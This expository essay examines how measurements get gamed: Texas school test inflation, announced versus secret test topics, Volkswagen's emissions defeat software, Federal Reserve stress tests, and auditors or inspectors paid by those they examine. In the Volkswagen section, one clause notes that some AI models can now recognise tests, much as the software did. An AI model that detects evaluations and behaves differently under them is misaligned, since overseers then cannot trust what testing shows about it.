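Phelps, a persistent critic of the study, objects in the updated version of *Source of Lake Wobegon* that neither the district nor the tests are named, so nobody can check the work. The complaint is fair, although secrecy was a condition of access, and another district withdrew weeks before testing for fear that someone would identify it. The original essay, *The Source of Lake Wobegon* (Phelps, 2005), found no evidence that high stakes cause inflation. States with a history of low achievement had more inflation, even on tests with low stakes. Phelps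 does not deny that scores were inflated, but he disputes that high stakes were the cause. Campbell's statement about social indicators would suggest that they were, and results from one high-stakes district can't settle the question.

### The Texas test and the national one

In the 1990s Texas reported such large gains on its own test, the Texas Assessment of Academic Skills, that people spoke of a "Texas miracle". Pupils had to pass the test to finish high school, and the results affected the appraisal of teachers and principals. *What Do Test Scores in Texas Tell Us?* (Klein, Hamilton and colleagues, 2000) compared these gains with the state's results on the National Assessment of Educational Progress, a federal test that has no consequences for those who take it. Each pupil answers only some of the federal test's questions, so it can cover far more of the subject.

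Effect sizes, the change in the average score divided by the standard deviation of scores, put the national and Texas state tests on one scale. In fourth-grade reading between 1994 and 1998, Texas's gains on the national test were 0.13 for white pupils and 0.15 for pupils of colour, similar to those in the rest of the country. On the state test, the gains ranged from 0.31 to 0.49. In fourth-grade mathematics, Texas gained between 0.25 and 0.43 on the national test, well ahead of the country, so some of the improvement was real, but the rise on the state test was still much larger.

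The reading gap between black and white fourth-graders also differed between the tests. On the national test, it was one standard deviation in 1998 and had grown slightly, while on the state test it was about half as large and shrinking fast. Some of the strongest pupils may have been scoring near the maximum on the state test, which would narrow the gap artificially. But that would also have held down the state's gains, making the difference in gains between the two tests harder to explain.

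The comparison amounts to a subtraction:

score inflation ≈ gain on the coached test − gain on the second test

Comparing gains on the two tests is safer than comparing score levels. If pupils always try less hard on the national test, their scores on it will be too low every year, but the error cancels out when one year's score is subtracted from another's. The comparison can still be wrong if pupils' effort changes, or if schools start to exclude weak pupils from one of the tests.

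Differences in content are a more serious problem. If Texas schools taught the state curriculum better each year and the national test largely covered other material, the gains would be real, but the subtraction would count them as inflation. Klein and colleagues did not compare the content of the two tests in detail, arguing instead that reading and mathematics could hardly be so different in Texas from the rest of the country. That argument is persuasive for basic reading but less so for mathematics, where states may teach topics in a different order. A critic in the Nonpartisan Education Review raises the same objection to a later comparison of a Texas test with a commercial one, where the available evidence indicated that only 61% of the questions covered shared standards. The subtraction can also miss inflation if the second test resembles the first as closely as the parallel form did.

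Only months earlier, another team at RAND, the research institute where Klein worked, had compared states after allowing for their pupils' backgrounds and praised Texas's national results. The two reports can be reconciled, because Texan pupils could be doing well for their circumstances while the state test exaggerated how fast they were improving. Education Next's *RAND versus RAND* nevertheless treats the reports as a direct conflict.

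Klein and colleagues also gave three other tests to about 2,000 fifth-graders in 20 Texas schools, a few weeks after the state test. Individual pupils' scores on the state mathematics test and an open-ended mathematics test had a correlation of 0.46. School averages usually correlate more strongly because individual luck evens out, and averages on the three extra tests did, with correlations of 0.71 to 0.88. But the correlation between school averages on the two mathematics tests was 0.02, so a school's average on one was almost no help in predicting its average on the other. This pattern would appear if some schools coached pupils for the state test more than others did. The scores could then help a teacher compare pupils within a school even if officials could not use them to compare schools. With only 20 schools, however, chance could produce a correlation of 0.02 even if the true figure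 were as high as 0.4, and Klein and colleagues did not choose the schools to represent the state.

### When predictable questions help

Texas published its questions after each test and wrote new ones that looked much like them. Such regularity was common, and Jennings and Bearak (2014), in *"Teaching to the Test" in the NCLB Era*, used it to look for coaching. They found that pupils did better on questions about skills that had taken up a larger share of their state's test in earlier years, which suggests that teachers focused on what they expected to come up. This method avoids the problem of comparing two different tests, but good teachers might have stressed the same skills anyway because later work depends on them.

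Teaching to the test is not necessarily harmful. Lazear (2006), in *Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test*, makes the best case for telling pupils exactly what a test will contain. He compares pupils to drivers. If the police announce which stretches of road they will patrol, everyone slows down there and speeds elsewhere. If the police don't announce this, drivers slow down everywhere when the risk of a fine is high enough to worry them, and nowhere when it is too low.

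Suppose that a test covers 20 of the 100 topics on the syllabus, and that a pupil gains 10 points of reward for each correct answer. If the examiner announces the topics, the pupil will learn those 20 as long as each takes less than 10 points' worth of effort. If the examiner draws them secretly at random, each topic has a 20% chance of appearing, so the expected reward for learning it is only 2 points. The pupil then learns all 100 topics if each takes less than 2 points' worth of effort, and otherwise learns none.

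| Cost of learning one topic | Topics learned if announced | Topics learned if secret |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 100 |
| 5 | 20 | 0 |
| 12 | 0 | 0 |

In general, suppose a test covers *m* of *n* topics, and a pupil earns a reward *R* for each tested topic they have learned, at a cost *c* per topic learned. Keeping the tested topics secret produces more learning when *c* is below *mR*/*n*, and announcing them produces more when *c* is between *mR*/*n* and *R*. Lazear concludes that examiners should announce the exact requirements to pupils for whom learning is costly. In a mixed class where every topic costs each pupil less than 10, secrecy produces more learning in total if over a fifth of the pupils have costs below 2. The struggling pupils would learn nothing under secrecy, though, so a school that cares most about them might still prefer to announce the topics.

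This version assumes that topics are equally valuable and equally hard, that learning one doesn't help with another, and that pupils study only for the reward. It also treats the size of the test and the reward as fixed. A pupil with a cost of 5 would learn the whole syllabus for a secret test if the reward rose above 25, or if the test covered more than 50 topics. Real pupils also learn some things out of interest or because a teacher insists, which weakens the case for announcing the test topics.

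The choice of the 20 topics also matters. Blazar and Pollard (2017), in *Does test preparation mean low quality instruction*, note that teaching to a demanding test with realistic tasks might improve lessons. Shepard, who worked on the 1991 retest, writes in *The Hazards of High-Stakes Testing* that when tests covered only simple skills, teachers spent no time on harder ones.

Lazear's model is about how much pupils learn, and the test that makes them learn the most may be a poor measure of how well they know the subject. After an announced test, a perfect score shows that a pupil knows the 20 topics, which is useful to an employer who has the list. Bank regulators face a similar choice over how much to reveal about the models in their stress tests. The American school tests had the drawbacks of both announced and unannounced tests. Teachers could predict much of what would be tested, but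 parents had no list of topics, so when they read that their child was at the 67th percentile in mathematics, they took the score to cover the whole subject.

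## Known test conditions in car emissions tests and bank stress tests

Unlike teachers, who had to guess which topics a school test would cover, car makers knew exactly how fast the car had to go at every second of the official fuel and emissions test, because European law specified it. A maker with that much detail can improve a car's results in the laboratory without improving them on the road. Large American banks also know the conditions of their annual stress test, though less precisely. In this test, the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, estimates how much the banks would lose in a hypothetical recession.

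### The European driving cycle

Until 2017, European authorities approved new car models using the New European Driving Cycle. The car ran on rollers in a laboratory at 20 to 30°C, with the air conditioning off, while a driver followed a fixed pattern of speeds for about 20 minutes and 11 kilometres. The driving was gentle. In one of the town sections, the driver had 26 seconds to reach 50 km/h, and the car touched 120 km/h only briefly near the end of the test.

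Carmakers could lawfully prepare for the test in many ways. Technicians set the resistance of the rollers from a separate run on a track, where the maker could choose a smooth surface and low-resistance tyres. A car could start the test with a full battery, so its engine did less work recharging it. The maker could then declare a carbon dioxide figure up to 4% below the measured one. These small reductions compounded. Five steps that each cut the result by 3% would together cut it by 14%, and the car would use 16% more fuel on the road than its official figure, even if the owner drove exactly as in the test.

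The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, compared official fuel consumption figures with records from drivers, leasing companies and motoring magazines. It estimated that new cars used about 9% more fuel on the road than in the laboratory in 2001, and about 42% more in 2015.

A growing gap makes progress look faster than it is, whereas a constant one would do little harm because buyers could add it to the official figure. If the official consumption of the average new car had fallen by 30% over those years while the gap grew from 9% to 42%, consumption on the road would have fallen by only about 9% (0.70 × 1.42 / 1.09 ≈ 0.91). As with the Texas school tests, a second measurement is needed to show how much of the gain was real.

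Carmakers' use of the rules explains only part of the growing gap between fuel use in the test and on the road. Stop-start systems, which switch off the engine when the car is stationary, do save fuel in town, but they save more in a test with long pauses than on a motorway. Air conditioning also became more common, and the test didn't include it.

### Volkswagen's software

Volkswagen cheated on tests for nitrogen oxides, which harm the lungs. The software in its diesel cars monitored signs such as speed, running time, air pressure and the position of the steering wheel, which hardly moves when a car is on rollers during a test. The software ran the emission controls fully when these signs matched a test and cut them back on the road.

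In 2013, researchers at West Virginia University used portable instruments to measure the emissions of three diesel cars on American roads, and they published the results in May 2014. A Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides and a Volkswagen Passat 5 to 20 times, while a BMW mostly stayed within the limit. Both Volkswagens met the limit in a laboratory, so broken emission controls could not explain the road results. In September 2015, the US Environmental Protection Agency publicly accused Volkswagen of using software that detected emissions tests, and the company admitted that about 11 million cars worldwide had it. Volkswagen pleaded guilty to criminal charges in the United States in 2017.

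Legal preparation and fraud both made laboratory results a poor guide to how cars performed on the road. When a maker tuned a gearbox for gentle acceleration, owners who accelerated gently still saved fuel. But driving a Volkswagen carefully did not turn on its low-emissions setting, because the software recognised the test itself, as some AI models now can, and used that setting only during the test.

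Some cases were harder to classify. Several makers' software reduced the exhaust treatment when the weather was colder or hotter than a set range, which included the laboratory's temperature. The makers said this protected the engine. In 2022 the European Court of Justice ruled that such software was illegal if it would be active for most of the year under normal driving conditions.

In 2017 Europe began to replace the old cycle with a longer, faster one that has tighter rules, and it added road tests for nitrogen oxides. Since 2021 new cars have also had to record their own fuel use. The European Commission published the first records in 2024, for cars registered in 2021. Petrol and diesel cars used about 20% more fuel than their new official figures. Plug-in hybrids emitted about three and a half times as much carbon dioxide as their official figures, largely because owners drove on electricity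 much less than the rules assumed. A more realistic driving pattern in the test could not have corrected that error, but the on-board records could reveal it because they cover ordinary driving. A maker can prepare for ordinary driving only by building a car that uses less fuel.

### How the Federal Reserve tests a bank

The stress test projects a bank's capital ratio, which is the shareholders' money available to absorb losses divided by the bank's assets, weighted for risk. The Federal Reserve (2026) explains the procedure. The Fed first writes a scenario. In the 2026 scenario, unemployment rises to 10%, house prices fall by 30%, commercial property prices by 39% and share prices by 58%. Banks send in data on their loans, investments and income. The Fed then runs the scenario and the data through its own models, which project each bank's losses, revenue and capital over nine quarters. For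 banks with large trading businesses, the test adds a sudden market shock and the default of their largest trading partner. The Fed compares each bank's lowest capital ratio in the nine quarters with the legal minimum of 4.5%.

Suppose a bank has $12 billion of capital and $100 billion of risk-weighted assets, a ratio of 12%. If the models project that its capital will fall by $3 billion and its assets will stay the same, the ratio drops to 9%. The bank passes easily, but the 3-point fall still affects how much capital it must hold. The Fed adds an allowance for planned dividends to the fall and uses the total to set the bank's stress capital buffer, which is added to the minimum requirement. The buffer is at least 2.5%, and the most systemically important banks also carry a surcharge, according to American Banker's *Fed sets this year's capital requirements for large banks*. Ignoring dividends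 and surcharges, this bank would need a ratio of 7.5%, made up of the 4.5% minimum and a 3% buffer.

All 32 banks in the 2026 stress test stayed above the 4.5% minimum capital ratio. Their combined ratio fell from 12.8% to 11.2%, and no bank came within 2 points of the minimum, according to American Banker's *Banks ace stress test but no capital changes at stake*. Vigna (2026), in *Stress testing the stress tests*, wondered whether the tests were stressful enough. The pass rate can't settle that, because banks also increased their capital substantially after the financial crisis of 2007–09, and some may have done so because of the test.

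When every bank passes a stress test, the banks can still be compared by how far their capital ratios are projected to fall. S&P Global (2026) reported that Citigroup's projected fall shrank from 3.2 percentage points in 2025 to 2.9, while those of JPMorgan Chase, Wells Fargo and Goldman Sachs grew.

The combined fall of 1.6 points was the smallest since at least 2020, compared with 1.8 to 2.8 points in the previous six tests. That doesn't necessarily mean the Fed set an easier test. Economic output fell by 4.6% in the 2026 scenario, compared with 7.8% the year before, but commercial property and shares fell further. The Fed attributes part of the improvement to higher projected interest income. The 2025 and 2026 totals also aren't fully comparable, because ten more banks took part in 2026. Smaller banks generally take the test only every other year.

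### How predictable the losses were

In *Are the Federal Reserve's Stress Test Results Predictable?*, Glasserman and Tangirala (2015) examined how much each new round of tests added to the last. For 18 banks that took part in the 2009, 2012, 2013 and 2014 tests, they compared the Fed's projected losses on each type of loan, such as mortgages or credit cards, from one test to the next. The dollar losses in 2013 and 2014 had a correlation of 0.99, or 0.97 after taking logarithms, which stops a few giant banks from dominating the result. Someone who had the 2013 results could have predicted most of what the Fed announced a year later.

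Those correlations owe a lot to size, however. A bank with ten times as many mortgages as another will lose roughly ten times as much on them in any recession, and logarithms don't remove that difference. Loss rates do, because they divide the projected loss by the amount lent. Their correlations are lower:

| Type of loan | 2012 with 2013 | 2013 with 2014 |
|---|---|---|
| First mortgages | 0.53 | 0.70 |
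| Second mortgages | 0.10 | 0.41 |
| Business loans | 0.37 | 0.46 |
| Commercial property | 0.80 | 0.88 |
| Credit cards | 0.66 | 0.98 |
| Other consumer loans | 0.80 | 0.99 |
| Other loans | 0.17 | 0.55 |
| All types together | 0.58 | 0.74 |

One outlier lowers the correlations in the last row. In 2013 the Fed projected that Goldman Sachs would lose 49.8% of its business loans, of which it had few. Without that figure, the correlations for all loan types together are 0.84 and 0.90. Losses became more predictable for every type of loan, but two pairs of years are weak evidence of a trend. "Nearly perfect" fairly describes the correlations for dollar losses and for loss rates on consumer credit, but not for loss rates on business loans.

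Glasserman and Tangirala also looked at share prices on the day after the Fed announced the 2014 results. If the results were news to investors, banks with unexpectedly high losses should have done worse than the market predicted. The correlation was 0.29 in the opposite direction, but too weak to distinguish from chance. The evidence is thin because it covers only 17 banks and because the Fed announced at the same time that Citigroup had failed a wider review of its capital planning.

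A good test would also give stable results if the banks were stable. A bank holds many of its mortgages for years, so if the hypothetical recession changes little between tests, a sound model should project similar losses. Glasserman and Tangirala accept this explanation up to a point. A high correlation between years means that the second result adds little to the first, and both could be right or both could be wrong.

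The stability of the banks is a less convincing explanation for the trading results. Trading positions change much faster than loans, yet each year's projected trading losses accounted for about 90% of the variation in the next year's. But only six banks took this part of the test in all three years, and differences in their size probably strengthened the correlation here too.

They cannot explain the similarity between the two recession scenarios in the 2014 test, because the Fed applied both to the same banks at the same time. Each scenario set the path of 28 economic variables over nine quarters, or 252 numbers, which is enough to describe two very different recessions. But for the average bank, loss rates in the milder scenario accounted for 96% of the variation between loan types in the harsher one. Bank of America's losses were a little over 25% worse in the harsher scenario across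 all seven loan types. Some similarity is expected, since credit cards lose more than mortgages in most recessions, but the match was almost as close when Glasserman and Tangirala compared banks on one type of loan at a time. They concluded that the pattern came from the testing process and probably did not reflect how the banks would really lose money.

### Secrecy or disclosure

Glasserman and Tangirala worried most about how banks would respond to a routine test. Suppose two kinds of loan would each lose 8% in a real recession, but the Fed's model projects 8% for one and 5% for the other. A bank that moves $10 billion from the first kind to the second cuts its projected loss by $300 million, but its real risk stays the same. Knowing the model is therefore dangerous mainly where the model is wrong, because if the second kind really were safer, the same move would make the bank safer.

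This is the usual argument for keeping the models secret. The economists Leitner and Williams, in *Model Secrecy and Stress Tests*, agree that secrecy deters gaming but show it can also deter useful lending. A bank that doesn't know how the Fed will treat a loan may turn down a sound borrower to be safe. They find that secrecy is the wrong policy for a regulator that can choose the pass mark and is sufficiently uncertain about the bank's characteristics. The trade-off resembles Lazear's, in which pupils who find learning difficult give up when the examiner keeps the topics secret.

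The Fed and the banks argue for disclosure mostly on grounds of accuracy and fairness. Michelle Bowman, the Fed's vice chair for supervision, told Global Finance that capital requirements should not escape "meaningful public scrutiny". She also expects outside comments to help correct the models. Banking groups sued the Fed in 2024, complaining that opaque models made their capital requirements volatile, according to Hintze (2026).

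Banks' complaints of volatility can be consistent with Glasserman and Tangirala's finding that the results were very predictable. If the buffer of a bank with $1 trillion of risk-weighted assets rises from 3% to 3.5%, the bank needs another $5 billion of capital, but a change of that size hardly affects a correlation across 18 banks of very different sizes.

The banks have a good case that a secret model can stay wrong for years because nobody outside the Fed can check it. But they will probably report mostly the errors that overestimate their losses, since they have good reason to keep quiet about underestimates. Academics could report the underestimates, though they have less data and less money at stake.

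In October 2025 the Federal Reserve (2025) asked for comments on its models and its proposed scenarios for 2026. The final scenarios it published in February (Federal Reserve, 2026) were substantially similar. The Fed projected the banks' capital from the end of 2025, about ten weeks after it had shown them the recession it would probably use. In that time a bank can sell securities or buy protection against a fall in prices, though it can't replace its mortgages. It isn't possible to tell from the combined results whether any bank did so.

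The Fed's governors also voted in February to keep every bank's existing buffer until 2027, when they could calculate new ones from models that took account of the comments. The 2026 test therefore changed no bank's buffer. Michael Barr, Bowman's predecessor as head of supervision, voted against the freeze. In *Statements on Stress Test Capital Buffer Extension*, Barr (2026) argued that public comment on the models would make the tests stagnate, and that the freeze was an early example because it kept buffers at outdated levels. He also objected that the Fed had adopted model changes that made the test milder but not others that would have kept it realistic. The Fed described its changes as limited.

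The Fed adopted final rules on 30 September 2026 by six votes to one (Campbell, 2026, *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*). It will invite comments every year on the scenarios and on any material change to the models. From 2028 it will base the buffer on the average of a bank's last two annual results. The Fed expects the changes to roughly halve the yearly variation in requirements without much effect on their total, according to TNOnline's *BC dos EUA encerra alterações para elevar transparência e responsabilidade*.

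Averaging could produce a reduction of that size by arithmetic alone. Call a bank's results in three successive years *x*₁, *x*₂ and *x*₃. If only the latest result counts, the requirement changes in the third year by *x*₃ − *x*₂. If the Fed averages two years, it changes by

(*x*₃ + *x*₂)/2 − (*x*₂ + *x*₁)/2 = (*x*₃ − *x*₁)/2

When results vary at random around a steady level, *x*₃ − *x*₁ is typically as large as *x*₃ − *x*₂, so averaging halves the usual change in the requirement. The drawback is that the requirement lags when a bank takes on more risk. If the bank's projected fall rises from 3 points to 5, the average in the first year is only 4.

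The new rules also make one part of the test harder to prepare for. Banks with large trading businesses will face two market shocks a year instead of one, and the Fed will count the larger loss. A bank that has arranged its positions to survive one shock must still survive the other. Glasserman and Tangirala had recommended more varied scenarios, but a second shock will add little unless it differs from the first in kind as well as in strength.

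*Bank Groups Drop Fed Stress-Testing Suit After Overhaul* (Hill, 2026) reports that banking groups welcomed the rules and have since dropped their lawsuit. Barr cast the only vote against, and warned that the Fed would come to depend on a test without credibility. *美联储6比1投票通过压力测试改革* (鲍) reports that Christopher Appel, a former Fed official who now works for the campaign group Better Markets, considers the test increasingly hollow and wants the Fed to stop using it to set capital requirements. He would keep it as a flexible way to find weaknesses and challenge banks' assumptions. Banks would then have less reason to tailor their business to the models, because less money would depend on the result. But the Fed would need another rule to make riskier banks hold more capital, and banks would study that rule just as closely.

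## Examiners who are paid or chosen by those they examine

When candidates can choose their examiner, the examiner risks losing business whenever it fails somebody. The test can then become a formality even if the questions are new and nobody coaches the candidates. A factory may pick and pay the firm that audits its emissions, and a driver with an old car can look for a garage that tends to pass old cars. Banks taking the Federal Reserve's stress test have less freedom than most candidates for a certificate. A bank that dislikes its result can complain to the Federal Reserve or sue it, but it can't hire a different examiner.

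### What a certifier would choose to reveal

Even an honest certifier may do best by revealing very little. Lizzeri (1999), in *Information Revelation and Certification Intermediaries*, studied certifiers that learn the quality of sellers' goods and choose how much to tell buyers. He showed that in a class of such markets, a certifier without competitors does best by revealing only whether quality is above some minimal standard, and can still keep a large share of the gains from trade.

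A simple version of the model has four steps. First, the certifier announces a fee and a rule for what it will publish. Each seller, who knows the quality of their own product, then decides whether to pay. The certifier tests the products of those who paid and publishes what the rule requires. Finally, buyers, who know the rule but not the quality, bid against each other and so pay what they expect a product to be worth.

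Suppose five sellers with no costs each sell one product. Four of the products are worth 10, 20, 30 and 40 to a buyer, and the fifth is harmful and worth −20. Without a certifier, buyers can't tell them apart and pay the average, 16, for each. Now a certifier offers to certify any product worth more than 0, for a fee just under 25. The harmful product would fail, so its seller doesn't apply. The other four products are worth 25 on average, and buyers pay that for each certified one. They assume an uncertified product is the harmful one and refuse to buy it. So the four sellers pay the fee, even though it takes nearly all their income and each earned 16 before the certifier arrived.

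The certifier would earn less with other rules:

| What the certifier reveals | Most profitable fee (just under) | Sellers who pay | Certifier's income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only that the seller paid | 16 | 5 | 80 |
| Whether the product is worth more than 0 | 25 | 4 | 100 |
| Whether the product is worth at least 20 | 30 | 3 | 90 |
| The exact value | 20 | 3 | 60 |

A certifier that charges every seller the same fee can take almost the whole price of each product only if all certified products sell for the same price. If the certifier publishes exact values, the best product sells for 40 and its seller keeps 20 after paying the fee.

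In this example everyone who applies passes, and buyers can't tell a product worth 10 from one worth 40, but the certificate still keeps the harmful product off the market. Without that product, the certifier could earn no more than by passing everyone. If buyers assumed that any uncertified product was the worst one, worth 10, all four sellers would pay up to 15 for a certificate showing only that they had bought it. If buyers drew no conclusion from a missing certificate, uncertified products would also sell for 25 and nobody would pay the fee. But when every seller has a certificate, buyers never see evidence against their suspicion, like the employer in Spence's model who assumed the worst of anyone without a degree.

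Vague certificates are common. *Coarse Grades* notes that certifiers such as Underwriters Laboratories, which put pass/fail labels on products, typically keep exact test results confidential. The US government's voluntary Energy Star label shows only that an appliance meets a standard for low energy use, while the government's mandatory label for large appliances gives the expected energy cost.

Lizzeri also showed that competition between certifiers can lead to full disclosure. If a rival offers to publish exact values for a fee of 1, the seller of the best product would keep 39 with the rival, but only 25 with the first certifier, even if that certifier charged nothing. Once that seller leaves, the other three certified products are worth 20 on average, so the seller of the product worth 30 leaves too, followed by the seller of the product worth 20.

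This example treats quality as fixed. *Strategic Certification and Provision of Quality* (Albano and Lizzeri, 2001) lets the seller choose it, and finds that a certifier leads to better products, though not as good as if buyers had full information. The example also assumes that the certifier follows its own rule, which buyers can't count on when the candidate is paying.

### Pollution audits in Gujarat

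Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required its more polluting factories to submit an environmental audit every year. The factory hired and paid the auditor, who was supposed to visit in three seasons and measure pollutants in its wastewater and chimney gases. As safeguards, the rules barred an audit firm from working for the same factory for more than three years in a row and let the regulator strike off auditors who filed false reports. But a proper audit of a textile plant cost roughly 40,000 rupees, while factories reported paying about 24,000 on average, so auditors were probably skipping some of the measurements.

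Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different arrangement with the state's pollution regulator. From all 473 eligible plants in the regions of Gujarat's two largest cities, they randomly chose about half. For two years they assigned each of these plants a random auditor, paid from a central fund. Staff from engineering colleges repeated a random fifth of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors earned a fixed 45,000 rupees per audit in the first year, but in the second their pay depended on accuracy. The half whose readings came closest to the rechecks earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the least accurate quarter earned 35,000, and the rest earned 40,000.

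The remaining plants kept hiring their own auditors. Near the end of the experiment, the colleges rechecked a sample of these plants too, without warning the auditors beforehand.

At plants that hired their own auditors, the auditors reported that 93% of readings for airborne particles were within the legal limit, and that 73% were between three-quarters of the limit and the limit itself. In the rechecks, 59% of readings were over the limit and only 19% fell in that range. If factories had cleaned up only as much as they had to, or if the regulator had set the limit where most of them already were, the rechecks would also have bunched just under the limit. The rechecks also showed more very clean plants than the auditors had reported. This may be because auditors who never measured anything had no reason to write down an unusually low number.

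The pass-rate formula gives a rough estimate of how strongly a pass indicated compliance with the limit, across all the pollutants. As with the neck verse, the table assumes that every reading truly within the limit passed, so the likelihood ratios are the highest the averages allow.

| | Plants that hired their auditor | Plants with an assigned auditor |
|---|---|---|
| Readings within the limit, by recheck | 55.7% | 61.5% |
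| Readings within the limit, by audit | 84.5% | 66.9% |
| Over-limit readings that auditors passed (at least) | 65% | 14% |
| Likelihood ratio of a pass (at most) | 1.5 | 7 |

Ordinary measurement error will have made some clean readings fail, so the true ratio for assigned auditors is probably well below 7. But the reform clearly made a pass more informative, because the excess of passes in the audits over the rechecks fell by about 80%. Some false reporting continued, since assigned auditors still put 39% of their particle readings in the band just under the limit, compared with 14% in the rechecks.

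Some firms audited plants under both arrangements at the same time, and the same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit at a plant whose business it had not been free to seek. Better auditors volunteering for the better-paid work can't explain this difference. Nor can the higher fee have made auditors honest just by making them richer, because these firms had the extra money wherever they worked.

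Plants with assigned auditors also polluted less than the others, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations about six months after the last audits. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and it came from the dirtiest plants, so the share of readings within the limit hardly changed. Duflo and colleagues attribute this pattern to how the regulator punished violations. It threatened to close a plant or had its electricity cut off in fewer than one in ten cases when a reading was slightly over the limit, but in more than 70% of cases when it was over ten times the limit. A truthful audit therefore put the worst polluters at much greater risk of punishment than the others. The average depends partly on a few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group, and capping their readings shrinks the reduction to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations. Duflo and colleagues think the high readings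 are genuine, because those plants also had records of violations.

The experiment tested several changes together, so it can't show how much each contributed. Reported pollution at plants with assigned auditors jumped by about a quarter of a standard deviation at the start of the second year, when auditors' pay began to depend on accuracy. That suggests the bonus helped, though something else could have changed at the same time. The changes also support one another. Without rechecks, an auditor could pocket the higher fee or return some of it to the plant, and without random assignment, a reputation for leniency would still attract clients.

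Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate that the reform costs $1,300 per plant and brings benefits of $7,300. They also warn that over a longer period the people doing the rechecks might start to collude with the auditors. According to 3ie (2019), which supported the study, the regulator approved random assignment, fixed fees and rechecks in 2012 and put them into practice in January 2015.

### Garages that want drivers to come back

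Hubbard (1998), in *An Empirical Examination of Moral Hazard in the Vehicle Inspection Market*, found that inspectors at Californian garages generally helped cars pass emissions tests, even though the garages seemed to have a reason to be too strict. They also repaired the cars that failed, and over 90% of failed cars went back to the same firm for their second inspection. Inspectors could help a car pass by warming up the engine before measuring the exhaust, or by being lenient about the state of the equipment under the bonnet.

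State officials also tested about 2,500 randomly chosen cars a year at the roadside, and the drivers had nothing to gain or lose from the result. Hubbard (2001), in *How Do Consumers Motivate Experts?*, compared private inspections with these tests and concluded that private inspectors had cut the failure rate from about 40% to about 20%. At least half of the cars that should have failed therefore passed, which gives a pass a likelihood ratio of at most 2. The exception was recent models inspected at new-car dealers, where a warranty covered the repairs, which failed about as often as in the state's tests.

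Drivers could reward lenient garages without bribes, by going back to them. Hubbard found that drivers were 30% more likely to return to a garage that had passed their car than to one that had failed it. He estimated that failing one more car a month would, in the long run, cost a firm $46.71 a month in profit from inspections. Failing the extra car would be profitable only if the garage earned more than that from the repair. Inspectors failed more cars at chain stores and at firms with many inspectors, where each inspector has less to gain when a customer comes back.

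The state had managed to keep each garage's failure rate unpublished. Publishing the rates might not have been a good remedy, because many drivers would probably have used the list to find the most lenient garage.

Competition therefore tends to make inspections less accurate, whereas in Lizzeri's model it can make certification more accurate. In that model, buyers pay more for a product they know to be good, so the best sellers seek out the certifier that reveals the most. But a driver with a smoky car just wants it to pass, and the people who breathe the exhaust have no say in which garage inspects the car.

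The working paper *Competition and Misconduct in Certification Markets* (Barahona, Montero and Skorin, 2026) measured the effect of competition on car inspections in Chile, where the government decides how many firms may inspect cars in each area. It used more than 15 million inspections of cars at least ten years old. When a new competitor entered an area, the chance that a car passed at an existing firm rose by nearly 10 percentage points. The pass rate on the emissions part alone rose from 90% to about 95%, so inspectors rejected about half as many cars as before. Pass rates started to rise about six months before the competitor opened, perhaps because firms wanted to be known as lenient by then.

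The jump was largest where one firm had previously been the only one in the area. This could explain why a nearby competitor added only 1.8 points to the pass rate in California, where most drivers already had plenty of garages to choose from. Barahona and colleagues recommend giving each area to a single operator, with firms competing for the contract and not for individual drivers. They also report that air pollution rose by about 20% after a competitor entered. However, the government had mostly added competitors because the number of vehicles was growing, which would raise pollution anyway, so lenient inspections may account for only part of the increase.

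### Websites that apply for a seal

A lenient examiner also changes who applies. Edelman's *Adverse Selection in Online 'Trust' Certifications and Search Results* (2011) compares certificates from TRUSTe, then the best-known issuer of privacy seals for websites, with ratings from SiteAdvisor, which used automated checks to identify untrustworthy sites. In a sample of more than 500,000 popular websites, 5.4% of those with the seal were untrustworthy, compared with 2.5% of the rest, according to his summary in *Certifications and Site Trustworthiness*. The difference remained when he allowed for the sites' popularity and, roughly, their type. He disclosed that he was on SiteAdvisor's advisory board.

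TRUSTe (2006) rejected the conclusion, replying that on average 12% of applicants did not earn certification and that every certified site had to change something first. Both sets of figures could be right. Suppose 2,000 sites apply and 200 of them (10%) are untrustworthy, compared with 2.5% of sites without a seal. TRUSTe turns down 240 applicants (12%), 105 of them untrustworthy and 135 trustworthy. It then issues 1,760 seals, 95 of them (5.4%) to untrustworthy sites. The test has some value, because a trustworthy applicant is almost twice as likely to pass as an untrustworthy one. But sites with the seal are still more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as sites without it, so a visitor who knows nothing else about two sites should prefer the one without the seal.

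The same 5.4% would result if 5.4% of applicants were untrustworthy and TRUSTe rejected applicants at random. To tell these cases apart, someone would need to know how trustworthy the rejected applicants were. A comparison of sites with and without the seal shows the combined effect of who applied and who passed.

Lax examining can itself attract bad applicants, though. A dubious website may have more to gain from a seal than a well-known retailer does, and it has little reason to fear rejection by a lax examiner. Edelman (2006) pointed out that tough rules are especially unlikely when certifiers are paid for each certificate they issue and earn nothing for rejecting an applicant. Part of the difference may also come from what the two organisations measured. TRUSTe said its standards concerned consumer privacy, and a site could handle personal data as promised but still be one that visitors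 should avoid for other reasons.

### The allegations against Delve

Software companies often show business customers a SOC 2 report, in which an independent auditor gives an opinion on how the company protects data. Delve, a start-up reportedly valued at $300 million, sells software that helps companies get these reports quickly. In 2026 an anonymous writer using the name DeepDelver published leaked files and accused Delve of supplying reports without real evidence. DeepDelver also alleged in *Delve* that the company hosted web pages listing security measures its clients had never put in place.

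In a MedCity News column, *Healthcare's Assurance Infrastructure Is Broken. The Compliance Industry Built It That Way*, Clarence Chio writes that all but one of 494 leaked reports were nearly identical, down to the grammatical errors. Chio treats the allegations as fact, but he runs a company that sells software for checking suppliers, so he stands to gain if customers stop trusting SOC 2 reports. IANS Research's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) is more careful. It describes allegations that conclusions existed before the auditors' observation periods had ended, and that reports marked controls as effective when evidence was missing.

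Delve denies the claims. It says it does not issue the reports and that independent auditors are responsible for the final opinions. It also says what the accuser calls pre-filled evidence consists of standard templates.

The accusations and the leaked material are public, and Delve disputes them. An IANS Research article from the end of March 2026 left open whether the reports were false. Nearly identical wording doesn't prove that they were, since an auditor who examines hundreds of similar start-ups could legitimately reuse a template. A conclusion written before the auditor had seen any evidence would be much harder to defend. The best check would be to use the method from Gujarat and send a second auditor to a random sample of the companies to see whether their controls match the reports.

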